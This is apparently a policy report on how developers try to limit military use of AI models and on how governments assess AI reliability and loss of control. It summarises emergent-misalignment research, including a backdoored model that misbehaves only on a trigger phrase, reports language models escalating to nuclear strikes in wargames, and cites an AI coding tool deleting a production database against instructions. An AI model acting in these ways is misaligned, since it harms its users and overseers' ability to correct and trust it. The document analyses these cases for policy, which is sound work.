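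A government may also get a developer's system through another company. In 2023 the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, even though OpenAI's usage policy then banned "military and warfare" uses. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays this from Wired, which relied on unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered the service to the government that year, under its own terms. A developer can require resellers to impose its limits on their customers, but it then depends on a reseller to enforce them against a government that is one of the reseller's largest customers.

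### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received the same kind of Pentagon award as Anthropic, according to the department's AI office (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and to forecast for the department the risks of future models. The forecasts gave developers a chance to persuade officials before any dispute arose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the dangers of their own products.

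Serious bargaining began in early 2026, when the department wanted the models on its classified networks. xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). No published document shows that xAI kept any limits beyond those set by law.

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published extracts the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The third limit is broader than anything Anthropic had asked for, and could cover AI control of functions other than weapons.

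The contract's limits are narrower than that summary suggests. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition. The contract therefore appears to forbid only what government rules already forbid, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement, not approval of each target.

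OpenAI says the agreement locks in the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the limit. However, the published extract gives the directive's date, January 2023, only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

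On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a stronger surveillance clause to their deal. It rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Critics had been attacking the deal for days, so public pressure may have helped.

Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in late April that says its system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight. According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the contract also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who analysed the Defense Production Act, told The Information that the first clause has no legal weight, because it says only that such uses would be unwelcome. Some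 press reports described that clause as a ban. According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Suppliers do not usually change their safety settings at an ordinary commercial customer's request, but Google describes the arrangement as ordinary commercial access, with "industry-standard practices and terms", in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

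Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, told a critic she was not obliged to share contract language. The papers the government released in September include a section of OpenAI's contract called "System Oversight", with its text entirely blacked out. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified-network agreements, which could contain one.

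One released document contains a request for OpenAI to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that it rejected the wording and the department removed it. According to Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The records request covered only final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. Whichever version the parties signed, the document is good evidence of what the department wanted.

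### Hosting and monitoring

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can inspect requests as they arrive. Smaller programs called classifiers flag or block forbidden uses, staff can investigate patterns, and the developer can close an account. This is the most powerful means of control because the developer can respond to what the customer actually does.

OpenAI relies heavily on control over how its models run. They run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and employees with security clearances stay "in the loop". OpenAI argues that running models only in the cloud makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, since they would need a model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker one where the link works, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send coordinates to drones that attack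 without anyone's approval. A model controlling a power grid or an emergency dispatch centre would not need to be on site.

A developer can also learn less from monitoring military use of its system than from monitoring a commercial chatbot. A request to compare two sets of coordinates may come from a mapmaker or from someone planning a strike. OpenAI's cleared engineers could learn some of the context, since the contract lets the department send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. But their main job there is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public what they saw.

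Cutting a customer off becomes harder to justify as the function becomes more critical. If a model is helping to defend a base, a developer that switches it off during an attack may get the people there killed. Threatening to cut off access is therefore most useful before anyone depends on the system. Officials know this, and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade a system they rely on. OpenAI's power to change its classifiers seems to conflict with that instruction. The company restated its three limits in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but neither it nor the government has publicly explained how that power fits with the memorandum.

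### Withholding updates

A model installed on a network the developer cannot reach keeps working after relations between the developer and the government break down. The developer can still refuse to supply newer models. AI is improving quickly, so a military left with last year's model would soon fall behind one with the current model. The threat of refusal therefore matters to a customer that wants the best system.

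Withholding a new version does little to stop a use for which the old model is already good enough, and it can make that use more dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers and fixes the fault in a new version. If it withholds the new version because the military is using the old one to select targets, the military may carry on with the faulty model. A developer that objects because of the risk of error would find it hard to defend withholding the fix. It could send a warning without the fix, but then it would be relying on persuasion again.

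### Refusals trained into the model

Refusals still work on a network the developer cannot see, because the developer built them into the model beforehand. Enforcing them takes no extra effort or money, and they apply equally to a general and to an intruder using the general's account.

However, training a model to refuse certain uses works only if the model can detect them. A model that sorts pictures of vehicles by type can't detect whether its output goes to an analyst or is used to aim a gun. The developer also has to predict which requests a legitimate user will make. If it trains the model to refuse too much, the tool will fail at critical moments, and the customer will have a good reason to demand a more compliant one.

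Contract terms can help with that demand. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, in October the department issued standard clauses for buying "unbiased" AI, which let it notify a contractor of an offending output and expect a response within 15 business days. The clauses concern truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" and do not mention weapons, but an official could argue that a model which declines a lawful task on moral grounds is favouring an ideology.

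A government can also have the developer train out the refusals, if the developer is willing, or have another contractor do it, if the government has the model's parameters. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt that this would leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, as officials may assume.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model grade the answers.

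On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions for a user who was merely bored. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how common the effect was.

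One comparison model was trained on the same flawed code, except that the user in each example said it was for a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content. Another model, trained to put hidden flaws in code only when a particular phrase appeared, gave misaligned answers almost only when that phrase was present, so testing it without the phrase would have revealed little wrong.

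The most relevant comparison for a defence ministry is with a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often than the model trained on flawed code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that any model that stops refusing becomes malicious. Military training examples might also be more like the security-class examples, since they could show authorised people giving lawful orders.

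The study has other limits as a guide to weapons. It measured only a model's written answers to questions, and a model that writes that humans should be enslaved would not necessarily misdirect a missile. The effect was weaker in most of the open-weight models the researchers tested. It may also be reversible. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

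Still, nobody predicted that training a model on flawed code would change its answers about ruling the world, so a government can't safely assume that retraining a model for compliance will change only its compliance. The developer's safety tests cover only the model it delivered. The retrained model needs new tests, including tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change. The developer is best placed to run them, but the government may have just overruled it.

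### When the parameters are public

The developer of an open-weight model loses nearly all of these means of control once it publishes the weights. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang of Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model, Llama. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers' system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions.

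Meta's terms prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. The company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could not realistically enforce a licence against a foreign army.

ChatBIT was a modest system, trained on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta executive called a drop in the ocean. The researchers claimed it was roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4 but didn't explain how they had measured this, and they did not say that the army was using it. As described, it was an adviser, at level one. The case shows that a developer's ban can't keep its model out of military hands, but it isn't evidence that an army has given such a model control over anything.

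A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. It still objected to military use by China, but that objection had no effect.

An American agency that used an open-weight model against its licence would face more legal risk than the Chinese army did, but not much more. Under federal law, a copyright owner can claim compensation when the government uses its work without permission, but can't get a court order to stop it. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright covers a model's parameters.

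### Leaving the market

A developer that doesn't trust any of these methods can refuse to sell. The government may then buy from someone else or try to compel the developer to sell under the Defense Production Act, though it is uncertain whether courts would allow that.

Anthropic's refusal is the best available test of the second possibility. On 1 May (DefenseScoop, 2026), the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, and with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the aim as an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning that no single supplier's refusal should matter. Reflection makes open-weight models (DW), so the department now also has a domestic supplier whose product it could keep running without the supplier's help.

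Officials did not consider xAI's model as advanced or reliable as Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. In late April the department was still using Claude while the lawsuits continued, Axios reported. Anthropic's refusal therefore slowed the government down and probably left it with a weaker model for a while. For anyone worried about errors, that is a mixed result, because a government that insists on filling the role may use a system that makes more of them.

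The refusal may have affected the terms other developers got. OpenAI negotiated while the dispute was in the headlines, asked the department to offer every developer the same terms, and won its extra clause on surveillance within days. Two months later, Google accepted weaker language. The difference could mean that a public refusal strengthens a rival's bargaining position only while people are paying attention, but Google may simply have asked for less.

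Anthropic still has government customers despite refusing the Pentagon. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the company agreed a deal in late October giving civilian agencies and state governments a 40 per cent discount on Claude, and that it says about 500 public bodies now use the model. If all the leading developers refused the same use, the government would be left with weaker or open-weight models, at least for a time. But any one developer could win the contract by agreeing first.

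### Pressure from employees

Developers depend on engineers who are hard to replace and who can themselves refuse to do the work. Google gave up its drone-footage contract, part of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven, in 2018 after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. The company then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

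Maven continued after the protest. Palantir and other contractors took up the work, and Maven grew into one of the American military's main systems for finding targets. Google removed its promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that cited global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

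On 27 April 2026, the day Google signed the agreement, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked its chief executive to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur without their knowledge, so refusing was the only way to be sure of avoiding them, as Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reports. Their argument describes the monitoring problem fairly.

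Fortune (2026) gives two reasons why the employees had less power than in 2018. Google could point to rivals that had accepted the same terms, and could argue that refusing carried legal and business risks, which Anthropic's treatment had made easy to imagine. Far fewer employees also signed, even though the company was larger. Some objectors left. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had tried to stop the deal from inside, explains his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October over existing military contracts rather than fears of a future catastrophe, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

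Employees still have some influence on timing and the choice of projects. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept an earlier, unclassified deal with the Pentagon. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But Google's classified agreement lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, so another contractor might be able to build on them for work that Google has declined.

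## How reliable are AI systems, and the people supervising them, in such roles?

Dario Amodei's objection on weapons was limited to fully autonomous ones run by current AI models. In his February statement, quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, he said that today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and lack the judgement that trained troops show every day. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones may one day be critical to American defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want fully autonomous weapons and would not let a company dictate terms, but it did not address his claim about reliability.

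Amodei could mean that nobody can yet show the models are reliable enough, or that the models would make more mistakes than the soldiers they replaced. Public evidence supports the first, weaker claim much better than the second.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test a model in a real war, so they have tested models in simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set up eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model, for 14 one-day turns. On every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulation began in a calm world, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.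 They ran each model ten times from each starting point, for 150 runs in all.

The researchers scored actions by severity, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one. No model's average score fell significantly over the two weeks in any of the three situations. GPT-3.5's score in the calm situation rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could have used to predict the jumps.

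In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in only about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the calm scenario, but the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per run, so this was about one nuclear action per run. The base version of GPT-4 chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, and its stated reason in one case was, "We have it! Let's use it."

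*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and AI models advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats had gathered around an American carrier group. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then advised again after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating a team's discussion, 80 times for each set-up.

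GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore resembled the experts less, though their advice wasn't necessarily worse. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The models' simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they recommended. An officer who asked such a model to argue for caution might therefore get much the same advice as before.

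The researchers told some teams of human experts that the new weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. Forty-eight teams are too few to reveal a small effect, but a weapon's accuracy should have a large effect on the rules for using it.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Every turn went as follows:

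1. The model assessed the situation, its rival and its own judgement.
2. It forecast the rival's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war.

Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and notified only that side.

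At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. In games without a deadline, it usually stayed well below nuclear use and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

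The rules of the game also favoured escalation. Territory generally moved towards the side that chose the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. In some scenarios, models were told that their opportunity might not come again. So a model that kept escalating was partly just playing well. For a real president, winning a nuclear war would still be a catastrophe, so the refusal to concede in the game is weaker evidence of what the same model would advise one.

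### From a game to a fielded system

A simulation can show that a model has a tendency and that a deadline or a change of wording can bring it out. A defence ministry can't use that result to estimate how often the model would fail in service, because a fielded system would have different instructions, fewer options and officers around it. The model may also behave differently in a game than it would in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but named the countries after colours. Payne warned that newer models would soon supersede the ones he tested, and they now have.

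Only one of the three studies, by Lamparth and colleagues, had people play the same game as the models, so the other two can't show that models are more dangerous than human leaders. Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those games had different rules.

The studies tested judgement about war and peace, which matters more for nuclear command or for a president's advisers than for selecting targets. None of them tested a model choosing whom to attack, which is what Amodei objected to. How readily a model makes concessions doesn't show how well it can tell a tank from a tractor, so these simulations leave open whether a model would be worse than soldiers at selecting targets.

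There is better evidence for the weaker claim that nobody can show the models to be reliable enough. Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to test how such agents would behave in complex real situations. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a system's behaviour can be mathematically proven only for small, specialised AI systems, and further training changes what a large model is likely to do but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Both papers date from 2024, but the *International AI Safety Report* reached a similar conclusion this year.

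Reading a model's explanation before approving its proposal may not help much either. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. In another, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike but still predicted only another threat, and the rival struck that turn. A supervisor who read either explanation would have seen a correct warning, but the model still reached the wrong conclusion.

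### The person who checks

Governments usually respond to doubts about a machine by having a person supervise it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, can defeat this safeguard. Supervisors may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a recommendation they could have recognised as wrong. They may also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

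Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied these tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

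People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was about 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make them trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

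The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its upper end also depends on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. And participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

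In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those shares appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated the shares at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

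This is encouraging for militaries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain it, though they can't prove that. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice aircraft right compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Their calculation covers 516 trials by cadets, close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice, about 524 (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of nine conditions), so the 45 per cent seems to include many people who already had the right answer and kept it.

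Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Good officers should give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but this makes their judgement depend on the quality of other people's tests. If those tests missed a fault, the officers would be more likely to miss it too.

More accurate machines can be harder to supervise. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Neither aircraft experiment reproduces these conditions, since participants made only ten quick judgements each and knew that no one would die. The experiments also couldn't test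 whether people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning.

An army can also over-rely on a machine as a matter of policy, even if individual operators are unbiased. Early press reports said Israeli personnel had only seconds to check targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system that searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Better training for operators would not change that level.

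### Human error as the yardstick

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. People usually cite the Patriot shootings of 2003 to warn against trusting a machine too much. The Vincennes case is an equally good reason not to assume that a human decision is safer.

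People tire, panic and lose concentration. They are also too slow for the fastest tasks, such as aiming a Phalanx gun at an incoming missile, where the only alternative to accepting the machine's mistakes is to let the missile hit the ship. For slower tasks, the machine's error rate should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work, under the same conditions.

Adding a human supervisor to an accurate AI system can increase the number of errors. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the supervisor corrects a share *c* of those errors but also overrules a share *a* of the system's correct answers. The combined error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*a*. If *c* is 80 per cent and *a* is 2 per cent (hypothetical figures), supervision cuts a 10 per cent error rate to 3.8 per cent but raises a 1 per cent error rate to about 2.2 per cent.

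This doesn't settle the argument for removing the human supervisor, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If she can only stop attacks, not order them, her wrong decisions will let some enemies escape but won't cause an airliner to be shot down. That limit makes sense when the target is a truck that will still be there tomorrow, but not when it is an incoming missile.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Tired crews will make different mistakes on different nights, but batteries running the same model may all make the same mistake when the same unusual situation arises. An enemy who discovers that mistake can provoke it deliberately. However, one software correction can fix it in every battery, which crew training cannot do.

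The best-known American results concern speed and staffing. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 about twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting system to match the performance of a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Officials can reasonably regard these results as a large military advantage, but they are little evidence of accuracy. If a staff approves ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it will make ten times as many mistakes.

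### Evidence that could settle one role

It isn't possible to judge whether AI is fit for war in general, but it could be possible to judge whether it is fit for a specific job. For the drones in the earlier example, which hunt armoured vehicles in a valley without anyone approving each attack, the Army would first have to define what counts as a mistake and decide how many it would tolerate, with separate limits for attacking a farmer's tractor and for missing a tank.

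The Army would then need thousands of trials. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that the model attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the Army would need about 3,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a mistake. If the model made one mistake, the Army would need about 4,700. The trials have to differ from one another, since 3,000 pictures of the same tractor provide little more evidence than one. Even that standard might be too low. If the drones passed 10,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten attacks on civilians.

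The Army should give the same test to human crews, with and without the model's advice, including at the end of a long night shift, so that it can compare people, the model and the two together. It should also vary details that ought to make no difference, such as the wording of the orders or a deadline, because GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games suggests that a model can look safe under some conditions but not others.

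Such results would hold only for situations like those in the test, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones, for example by disguising tanks as farm vehicles. The Army would have to keep checking the model's decisions in the field, decide beforehand at what error rate it would ground the drones, and test again whenever the developer changed the model. But the work is feasible with recorded footage and a test range. If the model made fewer mistakes of both kinds than tired crews did, Amodei's reliability objection would be much weaker for this role.

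No comparable test exists for a model that advises a president on nuclear retaliation. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so officials can't check the advice against real cases, and nobody can stage 3,000 realistic ones. Officials would have little evidence that a model was fit for that role except simulations such as Payne's.

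## How do governments assess loss of control as a policy risk?

Governments have started to write loss of control into laws, codes and risk registers, but they define it differently and usually describe it without estimating its likelihood. A department deciding whether to give an AI system a control role may therefore have figures for the time and money the system would save, but no estimate of this risk.

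### Four official definitions

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a strict definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether cases with a slow and expensive recovery counted. The new wording includes them.

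The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control, which it defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's full list of possible causes, which includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

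The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control. The widest comes from a 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. According to the playbook, the bill's definition covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules or pursues goals they didn't intend. Only the last item on the bill's list mentions harm to humanity.

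California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most capable models report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury, but the law doesn't define the term "loss of control".

Two cases show how much these texts differ. In 2025 an AI coding tool wiped a company's production database, although its user had told it not to change anything. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a ministry lets an AI system dispatch ambulances. The system does what the ministry wants, but after ten years nobody is left who could do the job without it.

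| Definition | The deleted database | The ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No, because the user could easily regain control | No, because they class over-reliance as "passive" loss of control and treat it separately |
| EU code | Yes, if read literally | Perhaps: the ministry can't safely shut the model down, but the listed causes all lie in the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No, because the system follows its instructions |
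| SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt | Unclear, because the law leaves the term undefined |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to cover cases like the database, because a systemic risk under the code must have a significant impact on the EU market. They seem right, since a definition that covered every case of a chatbot disobeying instructions would not help rank dangers.

None of the four clearly covers people willingly handing over control, which is the route *Gradual Disempowerment* describes and the way governments normally fill control roles. The duties in these texts also fall mainly on developers. SB 53 requires developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", but its definition of that term excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

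The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might unintentionally cover one kind of handover. It applies to a system that operates beyond the scope intended by its "designers or operators". If a general uses a model to select targets against its developer's wishes, that use is within the scope the operator intended but beyond what the designer intended, and the bill doesn't specify whose intention counts.

### How a national risk register works

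Officials who plan for emergencies already have a way to compare very different dangers. *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026) is the public version of the British government's National Security Risk Assessment and covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains the method. For each risk, officials do the following:

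1. They describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the event after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
2. They estimate the chance that it will happen within five years. For malicious acts they use two years, because such threats change faster.
3. They place that chance in one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent.
4. They score the impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy.

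In the worst case for a pandemic, half the population falls ill. Officials put the chance of this happening within five years at 5 to 25 per cent and give it the highest impact score. Panels from industry, charities and universities challenge such judgements.

Cabinet Office guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says that every risk needs a worst case of the same kind, because officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Under the guidance, the worst case must rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

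Nobody has a record of severe loss of control comparable to the decades of river measurements that flood planners use, so officials can't tell which version of it is the reasonable worst case and which is a highly unlikely extreme. If they discard the most extreme versions, they lose the ones that worry many experts most, but if they keep them, they are comparing an extreme AI disaster with a moderately bad flood, which the reasonable-worst-case method is meant to prevent.

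The scales also cause problems. A pandemic already scores 5 for impact, the maximum, so human extinction couldn't score higher. The risk from AI may also change greatly over the five-year period. And the register is meant for events that begin at a definite time, whereas the ministry in the ambulance example could not say on which day it lost control.

A risk can be on the register even if it has never happened. The British list includes "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". But officials assessing that risk know which states have nuclear weapons and roughly how the weapons work, and they have intelligence and a history of near misses. Officials assessing the risk of losing control of AI in the next five years have to guess at the properties of models that don't exist yet.

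The British government has dealt with the problem by classing AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, which it assesses by a separate method. *Chronic risks analysis* (UK Government, 2025) covers 26 such risks. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) pointed to the chronic risks analysis and said that the technology department's own AI risk register does include such scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact scores for them.

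The new national register, published in July, still lists AI as a chronic risk. However, the officials who assess each sudden emergency must show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. The register also has a new entry for failures of digital systems, which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. A serious AI failure could therefore appear in the register as a power cut or a digital breakdown.

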